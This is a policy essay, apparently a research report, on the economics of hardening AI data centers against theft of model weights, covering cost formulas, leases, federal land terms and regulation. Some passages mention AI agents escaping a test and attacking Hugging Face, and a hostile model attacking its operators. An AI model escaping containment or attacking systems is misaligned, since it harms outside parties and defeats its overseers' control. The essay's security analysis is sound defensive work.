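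The size of the loss depends mostly on whether the company has another secure site for the model. If it does, it loses little by keeping the model out of this one. Otherwise it has to build a new site, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a US project takes about 24 months on average from approval to first operation, not counting early planning and land permits. A company under pressure may well run a frontier model unprotected rather than leave it unused for two years.

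But an owner can usually buy the features in the package separately. Suppose the features that can't be added later cost $40 million and cause no delay. If there is a 10 percent chance they will be needed, they pay for themselves when doing without them would cost more than about $590 million. The builder can install those features now and make a readiness provision for the rest, spending about $100 million today instead of $717 million.

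### How much of a company's capacity to harden

The probability in the rule is the chance that this building will need protection, which may be much lower than the chance that the company will need a protected building somewhere. Suppose a company has ten similar sites and a 50 percent chance of one day needing to harden one of them, but has not decided which. Each site then has a 5 percent chance, which is enough to justify a readiness provision at all ten. In the example, preparing all ten costs $1.02 billion on average. If the company chooses one site in advance and prepares only that one, the average cost falls to $481 million.

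Naming a site also gives attackers a single target. A company that depends on one building could lose the use of its best model to a fire, a power failure or a drone strike. Preparing a second site far away costs another $60 million, a low price for protection against that loss.

The company may need to harden only one hall at the chosen site, because the SL5 draft requires an enclave only for systems that handle the weights. A company that uses its strongest model mainly for its own research also needs fewer copies of the weights, and fewer buildings to hold them, than one that sells access to that model.

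A single 100-megawatt hall could be used to train models as well as to store their weights securely. At the ratio NVIDIA gives for PORTS-Pike, 100 megawatts would power about 35,000 GPUs. If each sustained 10^15 operations a second, the hall could perform 10^26 operations in about 33 days. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer operations than that to train. Future training runs may be larger, and reinforcement learning and everyday use also need capacity.

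Hardening that hall from the start may be hard to justify on cost alone. Suppose it costs a tenth of the site's $300 million, plus $30 million for items that cost the same whatever the hall's size, such as a guard post and a room for incoming data. If this hall alone opens a month late, the total is about $102 million. Preparing the hall instead costs $6 million now and, if it later needs hardening, about $105 million more after discounting. On those numbers, hardening it from the start is cheaper only if the need is more than about 91 percent likely.

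Hardening the hall early saves time later. If the company would otherwise run the model unprotected for six months while crews finished the work, the expected harm would be $1 billion, at $2 billion a year. Counting that harm, early hardening is worth its cost above about 12 percent. It is therefore most valuable at a company that wouldn't wait for the work to be finished before running the model, though such a company may also be the least likely to pay for it.

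Hardening every data center makes sense only if the dangerous model will run in all of them. A company that wanted to offer such a model to the public from dozens of buildings would have to protect each one, because a thief needs to steal only one copy.

Suppose ten sites hold the weights. A hardened site has a 0.1 percent chance of theft a year, and an ordinary one has a 2 percent chance. If the company hardens nine of the ten, the chance that someone steals the weights is still about 2.9 percent a year, mostly because of the ordinary site. Removing the weights from that site cuts the chance to 0.9 percent and requires no construction. So the company should decide how few sites need a copy before deciding how strongly to build them.

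A company with several large sites could reasonably prepare one fully and a second as a backup. If the operator is unlikely to wait for a retrofit, the company could also harden one hall at the first site. The remaining sites can stay plain, with a hosting limit that keeps the strongest models out.

### Building the wrong features

Early protections may turn out to be the wrong ones. Data center designers have made this kind of mistake before. Stojkovic and colleagues describe how conventional data centers relied on air cooling, standard Ethernet networks and a uniform power layout, which suited ordinary servers but suit dense AI racks poorly. Thiergart and colleagues write that new evidence may change their security requirements, and they list open questions in almost every area their draft covers.

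This objection is much stronger against full installation than against a readiness provision. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a fully installed package is the wrong one and the owner must pay for a plain retrofit anyway. Empty space and spare conduit suit many designs, so suppose they have only a 10 percent chance of proving useless. Even if the need is certain, full installation then costs about $1.67 billion on average, compared with $1.14 billion for readiness. Under these assumptions, full installation is never the cheapest option, while the readiness provision is still cheaper on average than the plain design if the chance of need is above about 3 percent.

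The builder should therefore install early only those features that would be useful under most versions of the future standard. A continuous floor and a separate cable route probably qualify, but a particular model of encryption device doesn't, because the owner can buy a better one later.

A readiness provision can also be a mistake, as with the capture-ready power plants that had the land but no pipeline. So the owner should recalculate the probability and the later costs whenever the chips are due for replacement, and release the reserved space if keeping it is no longer justified.

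### Whether a hardened site invites a dangerous model

The rule treats the probability of need as fixed, but building a hardened hall may raise it. A company that has paid for such a hall will want to use it, and managers may approve a dangerous model that they would have kept out of an ordinary building.

Whether hardening still helps depends on how much it lowers the chance of harm when the dangerous model runs and how much, if at all, it raises the chance that the model runs. Suppose hardening a hall cuts the yearly chance of theft if the model runs there from 10 percent to 2 percent, but raises the chance that the company runs the model from 10 percent to 60 percent. Hardening would then slightly increase the overall yearly chance of theft, from 1 percent to 1.2 percent.

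But if the company was already 80 percent likely to run the model, hardening lowers the overall chance of theft from 8 percent to 2 percent, even if it also makes the company certain to run the model. False assurance is therefore a serious objection if the operator is cautious but a weak one if it is reckless. Companies currently look closer to reckless, since Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI already have internal models that are hard to contain, and no company has said that it operates at SL5.

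The objection is stronger when the danger is the model itself. A building designed to stop foreign spies might reduce the yearly chance of serious harm from a hostile model only from 10 to 8 percent. That benefit would be canceled if the company became over 25 percent more likely to run the model. Version 0.1 of the SL5 draft has no measures aimed specifically at such a model, so meeting its requirements wouldn't be good evidence that a hostile model is safe to run.

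An owner can reduce this risk by deciding what the building is for before anyone wants to use it. The design basis should list the threats the hall was built to stop and those it wasn't, and set a separate hosting limit for each. A hall built only to stop theft could then host a model that spies want but that behaves well in tests, but not a model that attacks its operators.

A readiness provision creates less false assurance, as long as nobody mistakes "SL5-ready" for SL5. Before running the dangerous model, the company in the example would have to spend $400 million and shut down the site for two months, which would give people time to object. The expense could also tempt an impatient company to skip the work and run the model in the unprotected hall.

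## Why builders leave these features out

In the one-gigawatt example, leaving space and conduit for later protection saves money on average if the chance of needing that protection is above about 3 percent. Full protection costs far more and is harder to justify. An explanation of builders' choices therefore has to cover why they skip full protection and why they might skip even the cheap preparation.

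The public evidence that builders leave these features out is fairly general. IAPS concludes that AI data centers are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks that, on the current path, AI will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. Owners seldom publish their drawings, so outsiders don't know how many have reserved a room or a cable route. Much of the case below is based on economic reasoning and evidence from other kinds of security spending.

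### Much of the harm falls on other people

If a state copies a model's weights, the developer still has the original and can go on selling access to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) points out that the stolen copy may have none of the developer's safeguards. The state could use it for cyberattacks or weapons research, and the victims of those attacks would have had no say in how the developer built its data center. A model that escapes can harm outsiders in the same way, as happened in July 2026 when OpenAI's agents broke out of their test and attacked Hugging Face.

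IAPS argues that private firms are likely to spend too little on data center security because they don't bear the harm a breach does to national security or to their competitors. Competitors are harmed because a foreign copy of one company's model can compete with every other company's products. Economists call such harms externalities. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) warned that externalities may lead to "rational underinvestment" in cybersecurity generally. The underinvestment is rational because even a well-informed company that calculates correctly will spend less than society would want.

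One more term in the break-even rule shows the difference. Let H now stand only for the expected harm to the company while a dangerous model runs unprotected, and let X stand for the expected harm to everyone else. The company should install a feature now if:

C < p × (R + D + H) / (1 + r)^t

Society would want the company to install it if:

C < p × (R + D + H + X) / (1 + r)^t

Suppose a theft does $20 billion of harm, of which $2 billion falls on the company. The table uses the costs from the one-gigawatt example to show the probability of needing the features above which full installation is better than a readiness provision.

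| Situation | Company counts $2 billion | Society counts $20 billion |
|---|---|---|
| The model runs unprotected for three months before a prepared retrofit, with a 10 percent yearly chance of theft | 75% | 55% |
| The operator misses the need for protection one time in five, and a theft follows each time | 69% | 19% |

The sample design basis put the probability of need at 20 to 60 percent. Anywhere in that range, if the operator sometimes misses the warning, society would want full installation and even a careful, well-informed company would reject it.

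However, external harm doesn't explain why a builder would leave out cheap preparation. The 3 percent threshold for the readiness provision is based only on the owner's retrofit costs and lost running time, so a builder who cared only about money would still reserve the space unless something else prevented it.

### The owner and the tenant are different companies

On August 10, 2026, Anthropic and two investors announced Theseus Infrastructure, a venture that will develop data centers and lease them to Anthropic. According to Macquarie (2026), its funds and GIC, which manages Singapore's foreign reserves, will own the venture and supply most of the equity for each site. Anthropic will be the main tenant under long-term agreements, and the facilities will be built for its needs. *Anthropic is getting a fleet of data centres* (Dina, 2026) describes the arrangement as replacing capital spending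 with rent. The partners didn't disclose sites, sizes or costs. Anthropic promised to cover increases in local electricity prices, but the announcement doesn't mention security. That omission is weak evidence about the plans, for the same reasons as at PORTS-Pike.

Anthropic can ask for a shielded hall at a Theseus site and pay for it through the rent. It has good reason to if it expects to need the hall during its lease. A Theseus site is close to the best case for a rented building, because the investors are designing each site around one known tenant.

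A feature that only a later tenant will need is much harder to pay for. Anthropic would gain nothing from it, and the later tenant isn't there yet to be asked for money. Suppose the owners could spend $60 million on the readiness provision for a tenant who may move in ten years later. The halls would be empty between tenants, so the provision would mainly save construction work, about $500 million in the example. If such a tenant is 50 percent likely to appear, the expected saving is worth about $96 million today, which makes the provision a good investment for the owners and the later tenant taken together. But if the tenant bargains well and pays only half of what it saves, the owners' expected return is worth about $48 million today, less than the $60 million they would spend, so they don't build it.

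A data center's tenants can change. SpaceX, which owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, agreed in May 2026 to lease all of its Colossus 1 data center to Anthropic, a competitor. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) put the site at more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 GPUs, all available within a month. Anthropic had planned for usage to grow tenfold in a year, but it was growing 80-fold. Musk had been publicly attacking Anthropic three months before the deal. The designers of Colossus 1 probably had little reason to spend money on a feature for Anthropic's benefit.

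The Colossus deal also shows why a tenant may hesitate to improve a rented building, since it could lose the site. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, quotes Musk as reserving the right to take the computing capacity back if Anthropic's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity." Willison presumes that Musk would decide what counts as harm.

Most large AI companies rent at least some of their capacity. Dina reports that Meta has moved $279 billion of data center leases off its balance sheet and that Google guarantees $44 billion of rent on buildings it will never own. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in the Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025) that OpenAI relies on Microsoft, Oracle or another firm to operate its data centers. He added that before putting a data center in another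 country, OpenAI asks which weights it would keep there and what the security guarantees would be. So tenants think about protection, at least for the model they have in mind when they sign.

Responsibility is also split within a single project. *Securing Data Centers* (Dunton, 2025), a paper for the Security Industry Association, describes how construction contractors usually handle fences and gates while a security team handles cameras, alarms and door locks. Without one person in charge of both, the systems don't fit together. Specifications can run to more than 70 pages, yet owners may not see what subcontractors order, and nobody notices a cheaper substitute until it fails. A readiness provision is especially easy to lose this way, because leaving out an empty conduit causes no failure that would reveal the omission.

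### Companies compete to open first

Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a month of delay costs more than many physical protections. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reported in September 2026 that the two companies were looking for sites of 20 to 30 megawatts because their gigawatt projects were running late. A company that needs capacity at once will probably take an existing or nearly finished building, with whatever walls and cabling it has.

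Using many small sites also puts copies of the weights in more places. Ten 25-megawatt sites provide only a quarter of a gigawatt. If each holds a copy and has the 2 percent yearly chance of theft assumed earlier for an ordinary site, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 18 percent.

Only part of the hurry comes from rivalry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates the pressure to race into three parts: ordinary discounting (income is worth more when it comes sooner), harm that falls on others, and the contest for first place. Discounting accounts for most of the Phillips-Robins estimate and would affect even a company with no competitors. The cost of losing first place, however, disappears if every company accepts the same delay.

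Competition barely changes the choice between building now and preparing for later if a lost month does the same damage at either time. Suppose each lost month costs a company $300 million in ground lost to competitors, on top of the $417 million in the one-gigawatt example. Full installation, which delays the opening by a month, then costs $1,017 million. The later retrofit stops the site for two months, and counting those months at the same rate brings the break-even probability to 76 percent, almost exactly where it was without competition. Leaving out the competitive losses from the retrofit would make the readiness provision look cheaper even if the need were certain. Competition is therefore a reason to leave protection out only for a company that thinks its lead matters more now than it will in four years. Many managers probably do think so, since a company that automates AI research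 first may pull further ahead.

Anthropic has made the competitive argument publicly. Under earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, it promised to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place in time. In February 2026, it separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and wrote that stronger safeguards might be impossible without collective action (Anthropic, 2026). GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that keeping some of the old commitments, such as one of RAND's security levels, could put Anthropic behind competitors that don't match them, which it thinks would be bad for safety. The policy has since changed again, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

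This is unusually direct evidence that competition limits what a developer will promise about security. But it is a company's account of its own motives, and any company has an interest in claiming that nobody could keep an expensive promise alone.

Rivals could agree to slow down together, but models of such races suggest that the agreement would be fragile. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarizes a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms advance under a shared risk of disaster. The firms race forever if the risk is low and stop racing if it is high. Slowing down together is harder to sustain when each firm can hide its capabilities, and companies can hide the state of their security just as easily.

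Haste also affects construction. Dunton reports that operators now open one hall while crews are still building the next, so contractors work beside running servers. Perimeter security is sometimes not working when the data center goes live. A builder who wants to keep unvetted people out of a future protected hall from the first day has to do so while hundreds of contractors come and go on the site.

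### Buyers can't check what they are paying for

Suppose a tenant would pay an extra $40 million for a hall built by vetted crews from inspected parts, and building it that way costs an extra $30 million. The sale should go ahead, but the tenant can't tell such a hall from one whose owner only claims to have built it that way. If half the claims are true, the tenant should pay at most $20 million extra, and an honest builder loses $10 million on each hall. As honest builders give up, fewer claims are true and tenants offer less. The economist George Akerlof described this process in 1970, using the market for used cars.

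Independent checks could keep builders from leaving these features out, but AI data centers have no security standard of their own to check against. IAPS notes that a standard would let companies prove their security to investors, insurers and customers. For now, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, developers and operators either treat their sites as ordinary data centers or improvise their own controls, with no proven way to assess those controls.

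Buyers can't learn much from security incidents either, because companies may keep them private. IAPS reports that OpenAI did not notify the authorities of a significant breach in 2023 because it judged that the attacker acted alone and had no ties to a foreign government.

Some features are harder for a tenant to check than others. A tenant can measure how well a shielded room blocks a radio signal, or open a panel and look inside an empty conduit, but no test can establish who was on the site when workers closed the walls. Difficulty in checking is therefore a good explanation for poor vetting of crews and parts, but a weak one for missing floor space.

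Chip features face a further obstacle because few companies make AI hardware, which the Foundation for American Innovation observes reduces buyers' leverage. At PORTS-Pike, NVIDIA is the only chip supplier and has guaranteed part of OpenAI's payments, so OpenAI can't easily threaten to buy elsewhere. OpenAI does have some leverage, since NVIDIA expects to sell several generations of chips there. It also has its own chip team, which Altman described in the same interview. A smaller company that wants memory isolation independent of the host processor mostly has to wait until a larger customer asks for it.

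### Builders may expect the state to pay in an emergency

A data center owner could expect the state to supply guards, experts and money once a dangerous model is obviously at risk, and so have less reason to build in these features. Similarly, a homeowner who is sure the government will compensate flood victims has less reason to raise the house.

Altman has said something close to this about AI in general. In the October 2025 interview, he expected the government to end up as "the insurer of last resort" because of the size of AI's economic effects, though he didn't want it writing insurance policies for AI companies. Three weeks later, OpenAI's chief financial officer suggested that the federal government might provide a "backstop" for data center financing. Senator Warren's office (2026) lists this among several of the company's requests for public support, including tax credits and loans.

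The next day, Altman denied that OpenAI had or wanted government guarantees for its data centers (Bloomberg, *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI*, 2025). A day after that, US officials told reporters that the administration had no plans for a backstop (Bloomberg, *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar*, 2025).

That dispute was about investors' losses, not stolen weights. CIOL's *Let the market decide* reports that Altman made the same distinction. He thought OpenAI should be allowed to fail if it made bad business decisions, but still saw the state as the last resort in a catastrophe such as an AI-driven cyberattack on a whole country. Officials have ruled out rescuing investors, but nobody has ruled out government help in such an emergency.

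The effect on a builder depends on how much help it expects from the state. If the owner in the one-gigawatt example expects the state to pay half the cost of any retrofit and lost running time, full installation is never cheaper than a readiness provision. But the provision is still cheaper than the plain design if the chance of needing the features is above about 5 percent. Even an owner who expects the state to pay 95 percent should reserve the space if that chance is above about 51 percent.

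Builders may also leave features out because they expect the state to provide that protection. This is the most speculative of the explanations, because nobody has published evidence that a builder did so. Some reliance on the state is reasonable, such as waiting for the government to vet staff if only the government can do that well. Anthropic cites RAND's judgment that SL5 will probably require help from the national security community.

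### Managers get little credit for an unused safeguard

A manager who opens a data center on time and under budget gets the credit that year. Reserving a room for protection looks like waste if the protection turns out to be unnecessary, and if it is needed, the manager may have left by then. Suppose the need is equally likely to arise in any of the ten years after opening, and the manager leaves after three. The manager takes all the blame for the cost but has only a 30% chance of still being there to get credit when the room is needed.

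The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) says economic theory predicts that companies will spend too little on safety when the consequences come long after the decision, and that uncertainty about the harm makes it hard to say how much would be enough. It also says that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market are lacking.

There is better evidence from the building trade. Dunton writes that security is often the first thing cut when a data center project is under pressure, and that the resulting problems are discovered after all the others. What was cut then has to be retrofitted. Security teams often join after engineers have settled the structure, power and plumbing, which guarantees design compromises. But Dunton adds that data center owners cut security less often than owners in other industries, because the cuts can cause trouble with auditors.

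An older industry rule of thumb was to spend 1 to 1.5 percent of build cost on physical security. Dunton warns that this figure is out of date, since many projects now need more for integrated systems, compliance and work on sites already partly running. Actual budgets are typically 5 percent or less, and sometimes under 1 percent when major companies build at scale.

Those percentages mostly cover fences, doors, cameras and alarms, not shielded rooms or separate networks. At the unit prices in the cost model by Stojkovic and colleagues, the power and cooling equipment for a gigawatt costs about $9.5 billion, so an allowance of 1 to 1.5 percent would be $95 million to $143 million. The $300 million protection package in the example would cost two to three times that allowance, and the $60 million readiness provision would use about half of it. A manager who keeps to the usual fixed percentage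 would have to give up ordinary doors and cameras to pay for a room that may stay empty, and so could end up leaving out a provision that saves the company money.

A low percentage doesn't prove that a company spends too little. A square site with four times the area needs only twice as much fence, so the share should fall as campuses grow. The Security Industry Association also represents companies that sell security equipment, which benefit from larger budgets. The reports of late cuts are more useful than the percentages because they describe how owners decide.

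### The case that companies already protect their weights enough

Weights are among the most valuable things an AI company owns, so it should want to protect them without outside pressure. In May 2026 Axios reported that investors were expected to value Anthropic at close to $900 billion. If a theft cost the company 1 percent of that, it would lose $9 billion instead of the $2 billion assumed earlier. In the case where the operator sometimes misses a warning, the company's threshold for choosing full installation would then fall from 69 percent to about 35 percent. That is still higher than society's threshold of 19 percent, but well inside the range of the sample design basis.

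Companies have also acted on this incentive. In May 2025, Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards, which include protection of weights against non-state attackers. It says it did so alone and at reasonable cost, and it told Mills that it had delayed training a recent model to allow for more security. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI and the security chief of Fluidstack, a data center company, contributed to the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues, though they don't necessarily endorse everything in it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025.

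Waiting to build these features can also be the right decision. The SL5 draft is at version 0.1, suitable chips aren't on sale, and an owner who installs a full package today may have to replace it. In the one-gigawatt example, a sensible owner with a 50 percent chance of needing protection would prepare for it but wait to install it.

A developer could lose little from the theft of its model's weights, even if they cost a great deal to produce and the theft seriously harms others. The developer keeps its copy and will probably release a better model within months. A foreign intelligence service may use the stolen model without competing for customers.

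The lack of confirmed thefts is weak evidence too. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a theft may go unnoticed, and IAPS notes that Chinese state hackers have stayed hidden in important American networks for months or years. Companies' actions so far also fit both views. Some developers have committed to protecting weights against criminals and insiders, while others have made no public commitment, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Ordinary criminals are the attackers most likely to cost a company money directly, so a company that considered only its own losses would defend against them first.

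Technology isn't always the obstacle, either. According to RAND, operators could already build the secure inference data center it describes. Immature technology is a good reason not to harden a whole commercial campus, but it hardly justifies leaving out one small secure hall.

### Evidence that would distinguish the two views

Low spending alone can't settle the question, since both views predict it. They differ on what a company does while it isn't spending.

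| Evidence | If companies are waiting sensibly | If they are neglecting protection |
|---|---|---|
| Drawings for new buildings | They include space, separate cable routes and a hall closed to unvetted people | They include none of these, even where the cost is small and the opening date wouldn't move |
| Plans for later work | The company has named what would trigger a retrofit and has a budget for it | It has no trigger or no budget |
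| Rented and company-owned halls with similar models | They have similar provisions | Rented halls have fewer |
| Items that owners cut late in a project | Mostly features that a crew could add just as well later | Security features of every kind, including ones that nobody can add later |
| Designs after the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face | Companies revised the plans for unbuilt sites | The plans stayed the same |

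Comparing rented halls with company-owned ones would also help separate the causes. If both lack preparation, the split between owner and tenant can't be the main reason, and haste or managers' incentives become more likely explanations.

For now, the case that companies underinvest is stronger for full protection than for cheap preparation, such as reserving space and conduit. Companies have a clear reason to spend less on protection than society would want, because a failure would also harm people outside the company. Anthropic has said that the strongest safeguards might be impossible without collective action. There are several plausible ways a project could lose reserved space and conduit, but there is no count of how many projects did.

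PORTS-Pike could provide early evidence of why builders leave these features out, because OpenAI said in August 2026 that the site design was not yet final. If the finished drawings reserve neither room for the features nor a separate cable route in any of the 17 buildings, a sensible decision to wait would be a poor explanation, since an owner who planned to add protection later would have left space for it.

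## Contracts, standards and tests that get them built and keep them working

The best time to ask a builder for security is when the builder needs something. The builder first needs land, power and permits, then a tenant's signature on the lease, and finally the tenant's acceptance of the finished hall.

### Land, power and permits

In February 2025 the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP) proposed that the US government create "special compute zones" for AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. The government would help finance their power plants and speed up their permits. In return, AI and computing companies would commit to protecting their models from foreign states. IFP argues that spending on strong security can put a company behind its competitors, and that getting power sooner would make that spending commercially sensible.

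In the one-gigawatt example, full protection costs $717 million, including the cost of the month it adds to construction. Each month of delay costs about $417 million, so getting a permit two months sooner would save enough to cover the protection.

IFP's list of standards for these companies is weaker than the exchange. Most of the standards concern sensitive data, software and cloud services, so a builder could meet them all and still pour an ordinary floor. IFP concedes that the list is incomplete as a defense against the most capable attackers, so it wants the energy and defense departments to help design secure sites, the National Security Agency to help describe the threats, and government teams to test the finished data centers by attacking them.

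The CHIPS Act, which subsidizes US chip factories, is a precedent for attaching security conditions to public money. It lets the Commerce Department require regular security reports and take money back from companies that break the conditions. Regulators would need similar powers over compute zones, because a company could meet every condition when it gets its permit, then fill the reserved rooms with other equipment a year later.

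The government has already given up some of its bargaining power, because a developer who can get fast permits without making security commitments has little reason to make any. A January 2025 order from President Biden attached security requirements to AI data centers on federal land, though IFP thought them too weak. President Trump revoked the order that July, according to DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations*, and told agencies to speed up data center permits.

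### Terms on federal land

In early 2026 the Army invited bids to build data centers on four bases, with 50-year leases. DefenseScoop reports that bidders had to submit a plan for cyber, physical and supply-chain risks, and that the Army aimed to "maximize" its financial return. By the end of November the Army had opened nine bases to developers. *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that developers there must be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails. The 14-day rule is much easier to enforce than a promise to submit a security plan, because an inspector can test it.

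A data center built on a military base may not get military protection. The U.S. Air Force's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions* covers sites on five bases and says they will mainly serve commercial customers. Where possible, the Air Force will move the base fence so that workers can reach the data center without passing through base security. Where it can't, construction crews and operators will have to meet the base's security requirements. A builder who wants vetted crews should prefer a site inside the fence.

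Some of the Department of Energy's terms for Oak Ridge, Tennessee, concern who the developer is. DOE (2025) banned "entities of concern," required bidders to disclose foreign connections, and included a review of technology and economic security. By August 2026, the department was not accepting the Oak Ridge proposals and had turned to Kentucky and Ohio (Pounds, *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*). The Kentucky project is at a former enrichment plant in Paducah (Tamborrino, 2026, *$100B data center campus coming to DOE land in Kentucky*). In Ohio, SB Energy has leased some of the department's land for PORTS-Pike.

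None of the terms reported so far requires space or cable routes for later containment, but agencies could check for them during inspections. Doran, Morton and colleagues (2026) explain in *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* that the Army's leases include inspection rights, which are usually more limited in private ground leases. When the government is also a customer, its contracts typically add security controls, incident reports and audits, and a company that gives it false information can face fraud charges.

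### NIST's draft

A lease or permit that requires strong security should cite a document that defines it. NIST published its draft of SP 800-239, the analysis by Guo and Tomlinson, on July 27, 2026, and took comments until September 25. No revised version appeared to be public by early December.

Guo and Tomlinson cover only the computing environment: access, management, computation and data storage. They leave the site perimeter, the building, the controls for power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to a related initiative. Their draft therefore gives a builder almost no help with walls, shielding or vetted construction crews, which are the hardest things to add later. They say that some high-security data centers can limit the rate at which data passes through their gateways. They also recommend "verification-by-design," meaning tests and compliance checks from the earliest stages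 of development.

Guidance on buildings may follow. *Securing AI Data Center*, NIST's announcement of its July workshop, lists facility construction and physical security among the topics. The guidance would have to come soon to affect the first building at PORTS-Pike, which is due in 2028.

The draft is voluntary, but the law firm Wiley Rein's *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) notes that earlier NIST publications became requirements in federal contracts. The paper also says the draft emphasizes the duties of data center operators over those of tenants and model owners. At PORTS-Pike, SB Energy will operate the buildings and OpenAI will run models in them, so a contract that assigns duties to "the operator" should specify which company that is.

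The Foundation for American Innovation suggests starting from NIST's controls for high-impact systems until there is an AI standard, and recording where AI hardware needs something different. It also finds that current standards rarely require enough protection against electromagnetic leaks at unclassified sites, so a tenant who wants a shielded room has to specify it in the lease. The tenant can use wording from the SL5 draft.

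### What to put in the lease

Large tenants already write security into leases. GSA (2026), the agency that rents buildings for the US government, includes cybersecurity and identity checks on contractors' staff in its standard clauses. An AI company needs at least four more:

- **Retrofit rights.** The tenant may order a listed set of protections, at a price set by a formula in the lease. If the parties leave the price until later, the landlord can hold out for more, because delay costs the tenant so much.
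- **Reserved space.** A drawing attached to the lease marks the rooms, conduit, floor strength, power and cooling that nobody may use for anything else without both parties' written consent.
- **Access to the structure.** The tenant's inspectors may enter during construction, see the walls before workers close them, and keep the photographs and supplier records.
- **Downtime.** The lease says who pays while the hall is idle.

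The downtime clause involves the most money. In the one-gigawatt example, lost running time makes up about two-thirds of the cost of a prepared retrofit. The landlord has a reason to obstruct the work if rent stops while it is done, but its crew has no reason to hurry if the tenant pays rent however long it takes. The tenant could reasonably pay rent for the planned period, with the landlord giving up rent for any overrun it causes. Lenders should approve this clause at the start, since they may be relying on the rent to repay the loan.

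All four clauses should also bind anyone who buys the building. Each building at PORTS-Pike has its own lease, but several buildings may share cable routes and guard posts. The parties would also need a site-wide agreement, or the owner could block a retrofit in one building by giving away a cable route outside it.

### What the law requires

California, New York and Illinois have laws for large frontier developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) describes the main duties in all three states, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) describes the Illinois audits. The table adds the European Union's AI Act, which covers the most capable general-purpose models.

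| Law | Main duties | What it asks of the building |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Published safety framework, whistleblower protections, incident reports within 15 days | Nothing specific, but the framework must cover how the developer secures unreleased weights |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | No design rules |
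| Illinois SB 315, from the start of 2027 | Similar to the other states, plus yearly independent audits from 2028 | No design rules |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, since August 2025 | Risk assessment, incident reports, cybersecurity | "Adequate" cybersecurity for the model's physical infrastructure |

The European law comes closest to regulating facility design, but the article doesn't specify what is adequate for a wall or a cable route. The state laws apply to the model's developer, not to a landlord such as SB Energy. New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, far less than the $60 million readiness provision in the example.

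A developer could still use these laws to make its promises harder to drop. If it promised in its published framework not to run any model above a certain capability in an unprotected hall, the Illinois auditors might check whether it had kept that promise.

US federal law leaves a larger gap. *The Invisible Backbone*, published in August 2026 by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), says that no existing authority matches the AI sector's risks. ARI wants Congress to have CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, form a team to check how well AI data centers protect their buildings, networks and staff, and to work with companies on standards that the government could enforce. The Chip Security Act covers exported chips, not buildings. *US communities face uncertainties as federal data center law expires* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that a law on federal data centers was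 due to lapse in 2026 with no replacement in sight.

Local governments are getting more commitments from developers. Two days after the November 2026 elections, OpenAI promised to publish a "local compact" for each site, as well as construction plans and noise projections before building starts. Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations*, describes promises on electricity costs, jobs and noise, but none on protecting models. A county could ask for one in its compact, although few counties have staff who could judge whether the company kept it. OpenAI's exception for "legitimate security information" should cover the layout of a protected hall, which the company has good reason not to publish.

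### Mandates or incentives

A mandate makes every competitor pay the same cost, so no company falls behind by complying. OpenAI asked lawmakers to make some of its November commitments mandatory for the industry, which suggests that developers mind a cost less when their rivals also bear it. Incentives affect only companies that want what the government offers, so a developer with private land, its own power and a willing county can ignore a special compute zone.

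But a mandate can lock builders into a poor standard. Suppose a law required full protection at 20 one-gigawatt sites, at $717 million each. If the package has a 30 percent chance of being wrong, as assumed earlier, the expected waste is about $4.3 billion. If the law required only the $60 million readiness provision at each site, with a 10 percent chance of proving useless, the expected waste would be $120 million. It is too early to write wall specifications into law, because NIST hasn't yet published its guidance on buildings, and Thiergart and colleagues are still deciding how much shielding a rack needs.

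Lawmakers could instead require the owner to prove in a drill that it can bring a named hall up to full protection within six months. An owner who will never host a dangerous model could opt out by recording a hosting limit that binds every later tenant and buyer. This would spare most ordinary data centers the expense and avoid a size threshold like the one British gas plants stayed just below.

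Full protection is better suited to incentives. The government could offer faster access to power or a long-term contract to the few sites that agree to harden a hall early, and could change the terms as the standard improves.

A new law would probably come too late for buildings that open in 2028, because their owners will finish the drawings before any agency can write the rules. Only the lease and the terms for using federal land are likely to set requirements for those buildings in time.

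### Inspection and acceptance tests

Builders use hold points, stages at which work must stop until an inspector signs off. A protected hall needs one before workers pour each floor and another before they close each wall. The inspector compares the conduit with the drawings, looks for gaps in the shielding, and asks about any object or opening that isn't in the drawings. The inspector should work for the tenant or an independent firm, since the contractor loses money whenever work stops. Inspectors also need to be on site every day, because a late inspection that held up the opening of a gigawatt site would cost about $14 million a day.

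Commissioning is the testing of finished systems before the tenant accepts them. The table lists tests for a hall with some protections installed and others only prepared.

| Feature | Test | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Shielded room | Transmit inside at many frequencies and measure outside, with pipes and power lines in place | At 100 decibels, a 1-watt signal falls to a tenth of a billionth of a watt |
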